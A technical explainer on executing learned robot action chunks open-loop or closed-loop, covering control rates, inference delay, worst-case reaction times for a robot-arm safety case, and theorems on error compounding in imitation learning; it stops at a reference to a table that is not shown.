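# Open-loop and closed-loop control for learned trajectory generators: control frequency and the safety case

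## What open-loop and closed-loop execution mean for a robot that generates whole trajectories

An open-loop controller runs a machine by following a fixed plan, whatever happens in the meantime. A closed-loop controller keeps measuring the result and chooses each command from the latest measurement. A toaster with a timer is open-loop because it heats for two minutes even if the bread is already half toasted. An oven with a thermostat is closed-loop because the thermostat switches the heating element on based on the temperature inside.

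Robots have long used both open-loop and closed-loop control, but only more recently have learned models generated whole stretches of their motion at once. Each call to such a model, called a trajectory generator, takes in the current camera images, usually with the joint positions and a written instruction, and returns a sequence of future actions. Each action is typically a set of target joint angles or a target pose for the hand, and roboticists call the sequence an action chunk. The robot carries out part of the chunk, takes new images and calls the model again. While it carries out that part, nothing the cameras pick up can change the motion. This works well when the robot's surroundings stay still and less well when a person or object might move unexpectedly.

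The prediction horizon is the number of actions in the chunk, and the execution horizon is the number the robot carries out before a newer chunk takes over. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* that engineers can vary the two separately, so a model may plan one second ahead while the robot uses only the first fifth of that plan. Using more of the chunk means acting on older observations. If an object moves while the chunk is running, the robot keeps reaching for where the object used to be.

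The vocabulary in this field is confusing because papers use both "open-loop" and "closed-loop" for the same practice. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which helped make chunks popular, lists "closed-loop action sequences" among its contributions because its robot replans from fresh images every few actions. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls this open-loop execution because the robot ignores its cameras during those few actions. Both terms are correct, but they apply at different time scales. For a robot near people, the main question is how long it acts without using new images.

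### The layers and their rates

A robot arm that runs on a trajectory generator has at least three processes running at different rates, and the model is the slowest. Many current systems use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large model that maps camera images and a language instruction to robot actions. *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, a survey of robot learning (Zhang and Deng, 2026), reports that one pass through a VLA takes 50 to 300 milliseconds. The replanning rate is the number of new chunks per second, often between one and a handful.

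The robot's software then takes actions off the chunk one at a time and sends them out at a fixed command rate, often 10 to 50 per second (10 to 50 Hz). Below that, a tracking controller compares the commanded joint positions with the joint sensor readings and sets the motor torques, typically 500 to 1,000 times a second. These rates vary between robots. Chi and colleagues' model produced 10 commands a second, and software interpolated linearly between them to send the arm 125. *Introducing Helix 02*, the robot maker Figure's announcement of its humanoid system, describes a setup at the fast end, with 200 joint targets a second and a whole-body controller running underneath at 1,000 Hz.

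The tracking controller is fully closed-loop, but it has no camera and measures only the robot's own joints. As a result, Zhang and Deng point out, when something disturbs the arm mid-chunk, only this layer responds, and it holds the commanded positions "whether or not that is appropriate". With a plain position controller, the further the arm is held from its target, the harder the motors push, and they stop only when the obstacle gives way or the arm reaches a torque limit. The controller cannot distinguish a box lid that the robot is supposed to press down from a person's forearm in the way. Some arms use a softer controller that gives way under load like a spring, but someone has to build that into the layer beneath the model.

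*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) presents a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence that returns a chunk of 50 actions per call. Most of the robots ran at 50 commands a second, so each action lasted 20 milliseconds, and those robots carried out 25 actions before starting the next chunk. The running example is a single arm with these settings. Its chunk covers one second of motion, but the arm uses only the first half, discards the rest, and goes half a second without new visual input. If its tracking controller runs at 1,000 Hz, it corrects the joints 500 times in that half second.

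A specification sheet could fairly describe this arm as running at 50 Hz, because it receives commands at that rate. But it is easy to mistake this for the rate at which the robot responds to its surroundings, which is 2 Hz. When a paper on learned robot policies reports "high-frequency control", readers should check which rate it means.

### How noise becomes a chunk

Replanning more often would probably help, but the time each model call takes limits how often the robot can do it. Much of that time comes from the way these models generate their output.

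Most of the trajectory generators discussed here are diffusion or flow-matching policies, where a policy is anything that maps observations to actions. They start from random numbers and refine them into a chunk over several steps. For the example arm, with six joints and a gripper, an action is 7 numbers and a chunk is 350. Generation begins with 350 draws from a bell curve, which would make the arm twitch violently if it executed them directly.

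Flow matching is the easier of the two to follow. Training uses demonstrations, recordings of a person steering the robot. Take a demonstrated chunk $a$, draw noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, pick a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and mix the two:

$$a_\tau = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau\, a$$

At $\tau = 0$ the mixture $a_\tau$ is pure noise, and at $\tau = 1$ it is the demonstrated chunk. The straight line between them has constant velocity $a - \epsilon$. The network receives $a_\tau$, $\tau$ and the observation $o$ that went with the demonstration, and training minimizes the mean squared error between its output $v$ and $a - \epsilon$. *From Pixels to Actions* (Fan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for its model, NEO-VLA. Other papers run $\tau$ in the opposite direction, which only flips some signs.

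On the robot there is no demonstrated chunk to aim at, only the current observation. The software draws noise and then repeats one update $n$ times, moving $\tau$ from 0 to 1:

$$A \leftarrow A + \frac{1}{n}\, v(A, \tau, o)$$

Suppose one of the 350 numbers starts at −0.4 and its right value is 0.8. With a perfect velocity of 1.2, ten steps of 0.12 each bring it to 0.8. A single step of 1.2 would also reach 0.8, so why take ten?

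The generator removes noise in small steps because the right value is often ambiguous at the start. Chi and colleagues use the example of a robot that has to push a T-shaped block from below and can go round it on the left or the right, with both routes in the demonstrations. Pure noise contains no information about which route to pick, so the output that minimises squared error is the average of all the demonstrated chunks. One full-sized step would land on that average, which goes straight into the block. A small step moves the numbers only slightly closer to one of the two routes. The next prediction is then closer to that route too, and by the last few steps a single route remains.

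Diffusion, the older method, differs in what the network predicts and in the update. In Chi and colleagues' version the network $\varepsilon_\theta$ estimates the noise still present in the chunk, and each step subtracts some of it and adds a little fresh randomness:

$$A^{k-1} = \alpha\left(A^k - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O, A^k, k) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)\right)$$

Here $k$ counts down to zero, $O$ is the observation, and $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ set the size of each correction. Training used 100 of these steps. On the real robot, a shortcut reduced this to 10, which still took 0.1 seconds per chunk on a desktop graphics card.

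Each refining step requires another pass through the network, so designers save time by repeating only part of it. *Reflex* (2026), a paper on serving robot models faster, divides a call into a vision encoder, a backbone that combines the images with the instruction and the robot's state, and an action head that does the refining. The encoder and backbone run once per call, while the head runs once per step. On a consumer graphics card, Fan and colleagues measured 85 milliseconds for their own model's backbone and 163 for ten flow steps. Cutting the ten steps to two reduced the refining time to 32 milliseconds and left the backbone as the slowest part. The cut also changes the model's actions, and they ran all their real-robot trials with ten steps. π0 is quicker, taking 73 milliseconds for a whole call on a newer card, including 27 for the ten flow steps.

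The usual scheme is also inefficient because it takes every action in the chunk through the same number of steps and finishes them all together, so the first action, which the robot needs immediately, waits for the fiftieth. *FASTER* (Lu, Liu et al., 2026) measures how straight the path from noise to finished action is at each position in the chunk and finds that the earliest actions follow the straightest paths. This makes sense, because the next 20 milliseconds leave little room for choosing between left and right. The method therefore finishes the first actions in one step and refines the later ones while the robot is already moving.

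The inference delay is the time from taking an observation to having the new chunk. At 73 milliseconds, it spans between three and four of the example arm's actions. In synchronous execution, the arm pauses until the new chunk arrives. Asynchronous execution avoids the pause by starting the call early while the arm continues with the old chunk, but the two chunks may not line up where the arm switches. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of an old chunk that goes over an obstacle and a new one that goes under it. A robot that switches between them halfway makes a violent jump.

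### Where the practice came from

Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) brought the idea of generating a whole trajectory by removing noise to robot learning with Diffuser, a planner introduced in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*. Diffuser treats a plan as a table with one column per time step, holding the state and action at that step. It refines all the columns at once, so a goal at the end of the plan can influence its beginning. In maze tasks they ran the complete trajectory open-loop, but in simulated locomotion, where a learned reward estimate steered the refinement, they executed only the first action and then planned again. They acknowledged that replanning this way was slow, and showed that starting from the previous plan cut the number of refinement steps to a tenth with a modest loss in performance.

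Two systems published in 2023 fall between open-loop and closed-loop execution. One is Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), which Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*. They used it to teach a two-armed robot, built for under $20,000, to slot batteries and open condiment cups from around 50 demonstrations per task. In its basic form, ACT predicts a fixed number of actions, called a chunk, and the robot executes all of them before observing again.

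ACT's final form, however, queries the model at every time step, which later accounts often leave out. It averages all the predictions that overlapping chunks have made for the current moment, giving the oldest the most weight, so the latest image has a small influence on every command. ACT can do this because it is not a diffusion model and needs only a single pass of about 10 milliseconds, half the duration of one action.

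Diffusion Policy, the other 2023 system, was not as fast, so Chi and colleagues had the robot execute part of each chunk before replanning. This pattern spread to the much larger VLAs. Black and colleagues tried ACT's averaging early on with π0, but it made performance worse, so they switched to executing chunks open-loop. Two models from November 2026 have settings similar to those in the 2024 paper. *ζ0* controls a humanoid, and *Any2Act* learns a task from a demonstration shown to it at run time.

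| System | Length of a chunk | Actions executed | Time until the next chunk takes over | One model call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, most robots (Black and colleagues) | 50 actions, 1 s | 25 | 0.5 s | 73 ms |
| π0, slower arms (Black and colleagues) | 50 actions, 2.5 s | 16 | 0.8 s | 73 ms |
| *ζ0* | 50 actions, 1 s | 24 | 0.48 s | 212 ms |
| *Any2Act* | 2 s of motion | 30 | 1 s | 180 ms |

In each row, the model call is considerably shorter than the stretch of motion the robot executes, so computing time alone does not force these settings, and the robots could replan more often. By contrast, the humanoid model *ω-0* (2026) uses only 8 of its 25 actions before it takes a new image, and each call takes 0.14 seconds.

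Running long stretches of a trajectory open-loop looks odd to a control engineer, because the standard way to plan ahead is model predictive control. This method uses an explicit model of the machine and a cost function to work out a sequence of future actions, applies only the first, and normally solves the whole problem again at the next step with new measurements. Zeng and colleagues observe that the best controllers of this kind, like the best policies trained by trial and error, replan as fast as they can, and that deliberately running long stretches open-loop is largely peculiar to imitation learning, the training of policies on demonstrations. But model predictive control requires someone to write down the dynamics and the cost, and nobody has good equations for the dynamics of a crumpled shirt.

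Designers use chunked policies for several reasons. Chunks hide the inference delay, because the robot always has actions to carry out. They also keep the motion smooth and consistent, whereas a robot that chose again every 20 milliseconds might alternate between the left route and the right one. A ten-second task on the example arm takes 500 actions but only 20 model calls, and fewer decisions mean fewer chances for compounding error, in which small mistakes carry the robot into unfamiliar states where it makes larger ones. Finally, chunks help with the pauses in human demonstrations, because a model that receives only the current image can't distinguish the start of a pause from its end.

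### The question a safety case has to answer

These reasons all concern how well the robot does its job. Whether it may do that job next to people is a separate question, which many safety-critical industries settle with a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks a top-level claim into smaller ones until a test, calculation or inspection can support each one. Because a safety case covers only the stated use, the same arm needs one case for work behind a fence and a very different one for handing cups to care home residents.

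For the example arm, the top-level claim of the safety case might be that a person who reaches into the workspace will not be harmed. The central question is then which loop the case relies on to keep that person safe.

If the answer is the model's own loop, the case must establish that the model responds properly to a hand in the workspace, under whatever lighting and sleeve colours occur at the site, and that half a second between observations, plus computing time, is short enough. A high success rate at folding towels is weak evidence for either point, because the task doesn't involve anything reaching into the robot's path. Average computing times are also weak evidence. *ζ0* does better than most by giving a 95th percentile of 221 milliseconds as well as a mean of 212, but one call in twenty is slower than 221 milliseconds, which is about one call every ten seconds on average for a robot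 that calls its model twice a second.

The tracking controller is fast enough for almost any purpose, but it detects a person only through contact, as an error in joint position or an unexpected torque. A safety case that relies on it therefore depends on how hard the arm can strike or press someone before a limit trips.

The remaining candidate is a safety layer, a separate and faster component that checks the model's commands and can slow, alter or stop the motion. A safety case built on this layer can treat the model as untrusted. The chunk may be stale or wrong, as long as the layer catches it in time, so the evidence has to cover the layer, its sensors and its stopping distance instead of the model. In practice, a safety case may well rely on more than one of these loops, but its writers still have to say what each one does, because evidence for one is mostly useless for the others.

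## What timing calculations show about reaction time and stability

Anyone who bases a safety case on the model's own loop has to state how quickly the robot can respond to a hand in its workspace. The inference delay $L$ and the execution time $E$ (the execution horizon in seconds) are enough for a first estimate. They also give a rough idea of which tasks such a slow loop can keep stable.

### From the event to the first response

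Reaction time is the time from an unexpected event to the first action that takes it into account, and it depends on when in the robot's cycle the event happens. If a hand enters the workspace just before the cameras take an image, the model computes for a time $L$ and the first action based on that image follows immediately. The reaction time is then $L$, the shortest possible.

If the hand enters just after the image, the robot goes through a whole cycle before it takes another one, and then the model needs $L$ again. A synchronous robot pauses for $L$ and moves for $E$, so its cycle lasts $L+E$. An asynchronous robot computes while it moves, so its cycle lasts only $E$. This gives the ranges that Lu and colleagues derive:

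$$\text{synchronous: } L \text{ to } 2L+E \qquad\qquad \text{asynchronous: } L \text{ to } L+E$$

If the event is equally likely at every point in the cycle, every reaction time in the range is equally likely, and the mean is the midpoint. The mean is $1.5L+0.5E$ for synchronous execution and $L+0.5E$ for asynchronous execution, a difference of $L/2$. Removing the pause shortens the cycle by $L$, but the average wait for the next image is half a cycle, so it falls by only $L/2$. The computation after the image takes as long as before.

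For the example arm, the delay $L$ includes both the model call and network time. In their 2025 tests of real-time execution, Black and colleagues measured 76 ms for a call to π0.5, the successor to π0, and another 10 to 20 ms for the local network, so 91 ms is a reasonable value for $L$. Their asynchronous method, real-time chunking, makes each new chunk continue smoothly from the old one. The extra computation lengthens the call to 97 ms and increases $L$ to about 115 ms. The model handles one call at a time, so $E$ can't be shorter than $L$. At 20 ms per action, the shortest possible cycle is therefore six actions, or 120 ms.

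| Execution | $L$ | $E$ | Reaction time | Mean | Hand travel at 1.6 m/s, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, 25 actions | 91 ms | 500 ms | 91 to 682 ms | 387 ms | 1.09 m |
| Asynchronous, 25 actions | 115 ms | 500 ms | 115 to 615 ms | 365 ms | 0.98 m |
| Synchronous, 6 actions | 91 ms | 120 ms | 91 to 302 ms | 197 ms | 0.48 m |
| Asynchronous, 6 actions | 115 ms | 120 ms | 115 to 235 ms | 175 ms | 0.38 m |

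Nearly all of the improvement from 387 to 175 ms comes from the shorter cycle. Asynchronous execution saves only 22 ms if the arm still executes 25 actions per cycle. A synchronous arm that replanned after every six actions would respond almost as fast as the asynchronous one, but it would stand still for 91 of every 211 ms. Asynchronous execution therefore improves reaction time mainly by making short cycles practical. On their real robots, Black and colleagues ran real-time chunking with at least 25 actions per chunk, so their timings would allow 175 ms with this method, but they did not test that setting. Only a comparison method, which averaged overlapping chunks, replanned as often as it could.

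On other hardware, asynchronous execution can lengthen the mean reaction time. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) gives 150 ms for a call to π0.5 and reports that real-time chunking makes the call 1.79 times as long, or about 269 ms. With the same $E$, the asynchronous robot would respond 43 ms later on average than one that stops and waits, though its worst-case reaction time would still be 31 ms shorter. In general, an asynchronous method shortens the mean reaction time only if it lengthens the call by less than half.

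A hand that moves 1.09 m before the robot responds can start well outside the workspace and reach the middle of it. The shorter distance in the table, 0.38 m, is slightly optimistic because it assumes a hand speed of 1.6 m/s. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, the 2024 edition of the standard uses 2.0 m/s for hands and arms and permits 1.6 m/s only for distances above half a metre. At 2.0 m/s, the distance rises to 0.47 m. A full protective separation distance must also account for the time the robot arm takes to stop.

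Many robots have far longer cycles than the example arm. Lu and colleagues' synchronous towel-folding robot executed all 50 actions of each chunk at 30 per second. With their measured delay of 80 ms, its worst-case reaction time is 1.8 seconds, which is acceptable for folding towels.

The means also apply only if the timing of the event is independent of the robot's cycle, which may not be true when people are involved. A synchronous arm takes its image and then stops to compute. Someone who sees it stop might well reach in, so that the hand arrives just after the image, close to the worst case. The arm then starts moving again and continues for half a second on a plan made without the hand. A safety case should therefore use the top of the range rather than the mean.

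$L$ is also easy to underestimate. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking*, measured 76 to 80 ms for the model, 34 to 40 ms for the network and 10 to 20 ms for processing and writing data to disk. They put the total at 122 to 140 ms, more than one and a half times the model's share, and that total excludes the time the camera takes to deliver an image. A finished chunk also has to wait for the next command slot, which can add as much as 20 ms on an arm that runs at 50 Hz.

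### Delay in a feedback loop

Reaction time describes the response to a single event, but some tasks need continuous correction, such as keeping a spoon over a bowl that someone else is holding. In these tasks, a late correction can be worse than none. If the bowl sways left and right once a second and the spoon follows half a second late, the spoon moves left as the bowl moves right.

Control engineers express this as a phase lag, measured in degrees of the cycle:

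$$\text{phase lag} = 360 \times f \times T$$

The spoon's motion lags the bowl's by $360fT$ degrees, where $f$ is the frequency of the motion in cycles per second and $T$ is the delay in seconds. At 1 Hz, a half-second delay produces a lag of 180 degrees, so the spoon moves exactly opposite to the bowl. If the bowl sways once every ten seconds, the same delay produces a lag of only 18 degrees, and the spoon follows it well.

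Sampling adds delay because a controller that measures every $h$ seconds, and holds its command in between, works with information that gets older until the next measurement. A rule of thumb in Technion lecture slides treats this as an extra delay of $h/2$. In a robot that executes chunks, $h$ is the time between images, so the total delay is $L + E/2$ for asynchronous execution and $L + (L+E)/2$ for synchronous execution. These are the same formulas as for the mean reaction times, so the example arm behaves roughly like a loop with a delay of 387 ms, or 175 ms with the short asynchronous cycle. The match isn't perfect, because a chunk is a moving plan and not a constant command. If the bowl sways regularly, a good model may predict some of the motion, but the extra delay applies in full to the rest.

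Designers use the crossover frequency to estimate how fast a disturbance a loop like this can correct. It is roughly the highest frequency at which the loop still corrects strongly. MIT's *16.06 Principles of Automatic Control Lecture 27* recommends keeping it below $0.6/T$ radians per second, where $T$ is the delay in seconds. A delay of 175 ms allows about 0.55 Hz, and 387 ms allows 0.25 Hz. So each sway of the bowl should take clearly longer than two seconds for the fast version of the arm, and longer than four seconds for the slow one.

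In a related formula from Lessard, the extra delay a working loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable is its phase margin (the extra phase lag it can tolerate) divided by its crossover frequency. With a phase margin of 60 degrees, a loop with a crossover of 0.5 Hz tolerates another 333 ms. A joint controller with the same margin and a crossover of 10 Hz tolerates only 17 ms, which is much less than one call to any of the models above takes. This is one reason to keep a separate tracking controller underneath the model, however good the model gets. All of these rules come from linear control theory, and a learned policy isn't linear, so they give estimates rather than guarantees for a trajectory generator.

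### Errors that grow on their own

How much a delay matters depends on what happens when no correction arrives. If a position-controlled arm stops above a table, the arm and the cup on the table both stay where they are. If the next chunk arrives 300 ms late, the task takes 300 ms longer. This system is stable by itself, so it remains stable through a delay of any length if the controller does nothing in the meantime.

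The standard example of an unstable system is the inverted pendulum, a weight on top of a light rod that a person or machine has to balance from below. The further it leans, the harder gravity pulls it over. Once it is falling, a small lean grows in proportion to $e^{pt}$, where

$$p = \sqrt{g/\ell}$$

with $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $\ell$ the length of the rod. For a 1 m rod, $p$ is about 3.1 per second. Without correction, the lean grows 1.4 times in 0.1 seconds and 4.8 times in 0.5 seconds, so two degrees become nearly ten during one half-second stretch of open-loop execution. A pendulum that starts at rest takes a moment to pick up speed, but it still reaches 2.5 times its first lean in half a second.

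Åström (2020), in *Feedback Fundamentals*, states that robust control of such a pendulum requires $p$ times the delay to stay below 0.33, which for a 1 m pendulum means a delay of at most 0.105 seconds. The limit arises because feedback reduces disturbances at some frequencies and amplifies them at others, and in an unstable system with a delay $T$ the worst amplification is at least $e^{pT}$. This minimum is 1.4 at Åström's limit and 3.4 at a delay of 387 ms, and better tuning can't lower it.

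The MIT notes give almost the same limit using a different calculation. They recommend a crossover frequency of at least $2p$ for an unstable system, and at most $0.6/T$ because of the delay. Both are possible only if $T$ is below $0.3/p$, or 0.096 seconds for this pendulum.

Åström also uses the formula to find the shortest pendulum that a system with a given delay can robustly balance. For a vision system with a delay of 0.02 seconds, the minimum length is about 4 cm. By the same formula, the example arm would need a pendulum at least 2.8 m long with the short asynchronous cycle, and more than 13 m long with the synchronous one.

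These rules keep a comfortable margin, and a designer who accepts less margin can go beyond them. Middleton and Miller (2007) proved in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants* that no single fixed linear controller can keep the pendulum stable for every delay from zero up to a maximum greater than $2/p$, which is 0.64 seconds at 1 m. They came close to this limit only with a controller that they don't consider practical. They also note that linear controllers that change over time can avoid the limit, and strictly speaking the theorem doesn't cover a learned policy either, but it would be optimistic to rely on a neural network having learned to avoid the limit.

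An arm on a fixed base that moves solid objects around a table is at the harmless end of this range, while a walking robot has to balance constantly and needs a faster loop to do so. But "stable" here only means that errors don't grow, so a stable arm can still hurt someone, for example by holding its position while their fingers are under the gripper.

### Late chunks and empty buffers

So far $L$ has been fixed. Lu and colleagues also treat the delay as fixed, but acknowledge that in practice it varies with processor scheduling, network jitter, competition for memory and operating system overhead.

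Black and colleagues recorded 50 calls to the model during a real task. The total delay was 109 ms on a stationary robot, with a standard deviation of 2 ms, and 139 ms on a mobile robot, with a standard deviation of 7 ms. The model's computation time varied by less than 0.3 ms on either robot. Almost all the variation came from the network, image resizing on the robot's own computer, and other software around the model. A faster graphics card would shorten the delay but would not make it much more predictable.

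These figures are good estimates of the typical delay but provide little evidence about the worst one. At two calls a second, 50 calls cover 25 seconds of operation. Even if all 50 arrived on time, they would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 6% of calls are late. Showing that fewer than one in a million are late would take three million on-time calls in a row, or about 17 days of continuous running. That result would no longer apply once somebody changed the network or installed another program on the computer.

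Engineers usually run the tracking controller on hardware and an operating system that let them work out the longest possible cycle in advance, but graphics processors and ordinary networks come with no such bound. Black and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Lu and colleagues report means, spreads or typical ranges, and none derives a maximum. Two of the systems predict the next delay by assuming that it will equal the longest of the last few, ten in Black and colleagues' case. That works well if the network slows down gradually, but it can't predict a sudden spike after ten normal calls.

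When a chunk is late, an asynchronous arm continues with the old one. How long it can continue depends on how many actions were in its buffer, or queue of pending actions, when the call started. The example arm starts a new call after every 25 actions, with another 25, or 500 ms, left. The call normally takes 115 ms, which leaves 385 ms to spare. When folding towels, Lu and colleagues' asynchronous robots executed 46 of 50 actions, leaving only four, or 133 ms, to cover a delay of 80 ms on the faster of their two graphics cards.

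*When to Switch* (2026) notes that even an asynchronous robot sits idle if the model takes longer to compute than the robot takes to execute a chunk. Longer chunks are one remedy, and the paper proposes a training method that makes them reliable. They make sense for productivity but have a safety drawback, because the spare actions all come from an old image, and a bigger buffer lets the arm move for longer without a new one.

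The buffer does set a hard limit on the age of the image the arm acts on. The last action in the example arm's chunk ends one second after the image. If the arm stops when the actions run out, it never moves on an image more than a second old, even if the graphics card fails. A few lines of code next to the tracking controller could enforce this limit, and a safety case could rely on it without any assumptions about the model. One second is a long time when a person is near the arm, but the designers can shorten it by discarding the later actions in each chunk.

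Designers also have to decide what the arm does when the buffer is empty, and they usually have it hold the last commanded position until a new chunk arrives. Synchronous robots pause this way in every cycle, and the pauses get longer with larger models. *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) reports that a synchronous call takes 103 ms with its smallest model and 243 ms with its largest. With the same $E$, the extra 140 ms adds 280 ms to the worst-case reaction time, because $L$ counts twice.

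Holding still can also cause problems. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the frequent pauses of synchronous execution often led the robot to drop objects. Stopping abruptly during a fast movement could also spill whatever the arm is carrying. Some robots can't hold still by repeating the last command they received. Black and colleagues note this about their simulated tasks, where the actions are forces rather than positions, so a constant command keeps pushing.

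Sometimes the robot's own safety functions stop it first. When Black and colleagues added 100 or 200 ms of delay to arms that averaged overlapping chunks, the arms oscillated violently enough to exceed a limit and trigger a protective stop.

### A fast response can still be the wrong one

In all of these formulas, the robot has responded once it carries out any action based on an image that shows the hand. If none of the demonstrations included a hand in the workspace, the model may well ignore the hand and continue towards the towel. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that reacting sooner doesn't correct a model that misinterprets the scene or chooses the wrong action, and that it can make such failures more severe because the robot carries out the wrong action faster.

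Timing calculations are therefore much more useful for ruling out a design than for approving one. If a hand can reach the gripper in 300 ms and the arm may need 682 ms to respond, the model can't be relied on to protect the hand, and more testing of the model won't change that. If the arm needs at most 235 ms, the model has time to react, but someone still has to show that it moves the arm away.

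## What theorems show about executing learned actions without feedback

Short cycles are better by every timing calculation, but a learned policy's corrections are only approximately right, and applying them constantly can destabilise a robot that would have settled by itself.

### How feedback can make errors grow

Take a single number $x$, the distance in millimetres between the gripper and the path it followed in the demonstrations. Without any correction, this distance shrinks by a tenth at every step. A correction $u$ adds to it, so the next value is

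$$x' = 0.9x + u$$

Suppose that a robot's error $x$ becomes $x' = 0.9x + u$ at the next step, where $u$ is the policy's correction. If the demonstrator never strayed from the path, $x$ and $u$ were always zero in the training data. The data then contain no information about how to correct an error, and every policy of the form $u = kx$ fits them perfectly. If training happens to produce $u = 0.2x$, then $x' = 1.1x$, and an error of 1 mm grows to 6.7 mm in 20 steps. With no correction ($u = 0$), the same error would shrink to 0.12 mm.

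Real demonstrations are messier than this, but for some systems no learning algorithm can reliably pick a more sensible correction if it produces policies of a common, simple kind. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved this in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*.

To state the result, it helps to separate two errors, here in the form that Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) use in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. The demonstration error $J_{\text{demo}}$ compares the policy's actions with the demonstrator's in the states that the demonstrator visited, and adds up the squared differences. The trajectory error $J_{\text{traj}}$ lets the policy run the robot from the same starting point. It adds up the squared distances between the two runs, in both states and actions, and counts at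 most 1 per step. Errors compound exponentially over a task of $T$ steps if

$$\mathbb{E}[J_{\text{traj}}] \gtrsim b^{\,T} \cdot \mathbb{E}[J_{\text{demo}}] \quad \text{for some } b > 1$$

where $\gtrsim$ leaves out a constant factor. A policy can therefore look excellent on held-out demonstrations and still drive the robot far off course.

The core of the proof is a pair of systems that behave identically in the demonstrations but need different corrections. With the parameter value that Zhang and colleagues use in their simulations, and leaving out a second input that doesn't affect the argument, the pair is

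$$\text{A: } \; x' = 1.125x + 0.1875y + u, \quad y' = -0.1875x + 0.75y$$
$$\text{B: } \; x' = -0.969x + 0.1875y + u, \quad y' = 0.75y$$

Both systems are stable without control input. In A, the factor 1.125 would make $x$ grow, but the effect of $y$ prevents this. The demonstrations all have $x = 0$, and the demonstrator keeps it there with $u = -0.1875y$, which cancels the effect of $y$ on $x$. A policy that imitates the demonstrator has to copy this cancellation, and in A that removes the effect that kept $x$ from growing.

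The policy can still add its own correction $ax$, which gives $x' = (1.125 + a)x$ in A and $x' = (-0.969 + a)x$ in B. System A is stable only if $a$ is below −0.125, and B only if $a$ is above −0.031. No value satisfies both, and the learner can't tell from demonstrations with $x = 0$ which system the robot is. With the best compromise, $a = -0.078$, the error grows by 4.7% per step in both. If the learner knew the dynamics, it could choose an $a$ that makes the system stable.

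In the full construction, the policy also has to learn a curved function from a finite number of examples, so some small initial error in $x$ is unavoidable. Simchowitz and colleagues derive several lower bounds, which differ in the systems and policies they cover:

| System | Policies covered | Growth of the error over $T$ steps |
|---|---|---|
| Stable with and without the demonstrator's feedback | Smooth, using only the current state, with any random noise independent of the state | At least in proportion to $1.05^T$, up to a fixed ceiling |
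| The same systems | Smooth on average, using only the current state, with more general randomness | Also exponential, but up to a lower ceiling and only in rare runs |
| Stable with the demonstrator's feedback, possibly unstable without it | All policies, including chunked ones and ones with memory | At least in proportion to $2^T$, up to a fixed ceiling |

An error that grows by a factor of 1.05 per step doubles every 14 steps, or every 0.28 seconds on an arm that executes 50 actions a second. Halving the demonstration error, which may take several times as much data, therefore gives the arm only another 0.28 seconds before the error reaches a given size.

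These are worst-case results. Every learning algorithm fails on some system in the family, but a particular robot arm may be nothing like that system. The bound for unstable systems also requires many state variables, at least 56 for a task of 500 steps.

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a system built from such a pair. As training went on, the policy's error fell on held-out demonstrations but rose when the policy ran the system. Random commands did worse than the learned policies at first but better than all of them in the end, because the system kept damping the effects of the random commands. A diffusion policy did better than ordinary regression, and executing four or eight actions per chunk improved it further.

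The results in the first two rows of the table are limited to policies that choose each action from the current state alone. They don't apply to chunks, because the tenth action of a chunk, for example, depends on a state nine steps old.

### When longer chunks keep errors bounded

Escaping a lower bound doesn't yet prove that chunks work. Zhang and colleagues supply that proof for robots with a property called exponential incremental input-to-state stability. Suppose the same robot runs twice, from different starting states $x_1$ and $x'_1$ and with different commands $u_k$ and $u'_k$. The robot has the property if there are constants $C \ge 1$ and $\rho$ between 0 and 1 such that, at every step $t$,

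$$\|x_t - x'_t\| \le C\rho^{t-1}\|x_1 - x'_1\| + C\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\rho^{\,t-1-k}\|u_k - u'_k\|$$

When two runs receive identical commands, the initial gap between them shrinks at a rate set by $\rho$. If some commands differ, the effect of each difference fades in the same way. The constant $C$ allows the gap to grow at first. "Incremental" means that the definition compares two runs with each other rather than one run with a fixed resting point, which suits a robot that is supposed to keep moving.

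The theorem assumes that the robot has this property without any feedback from the policy. It treats a chunk as the actions the policy would take if it ran on an internal model of the robot, and it requires that the policy keeps this internal model stable. The model may be quite wrong about the real robot. If $L$ limits how sharply the policy's action changes with the state, and the robot executes chunks of length

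$$\ell > \frac{\log\big(\text{poly}(L, C)\big)}{\log(1/\rho)}$$

where "poly" stands for some polynomial, then $J_{\text{traj}}$ is at most a constant times $J_{\text{demo}}$. That constant doesn't depend on the length of the task, so the exponential factor is gone.

The gripper example shows how this works. Keep the bad policy $u = 0.2x$, and suppose it generates chunks as if the system were $x' = 0.6x + u$. In this internal model the error shrinks to 0.8 of its size at each step, so a chunk that starts at error $x$ contains the corrections $0.2x$, $0.16x$, $0.128x$ and so on. On the real system, the original error decays as $0.9^n$ and these corrections add $2(0.9^n - 0.8^n)$ times $x$. After a chunk of $n$ actions the error has been multiplied by

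$$3(0.9^n) - 2(0.8^n)$$

This factor is 0.83 for ten actions and 0.34 for twenty. The policy still pushes the wrong way, but its pushes weaken over the chunk, and the robot's own stability outweighs them. If the policy received a new observation at every step, it would respond to the error it had just enlarged by pushing harder.

Short chunks aren't enough, however. The factor is 1.1 for one action, rises to 1.16 for three, and first drops below 1 at eight. The table shows how large a 1 mm error becomes after 20 steps in this system and in two others under the same policy.

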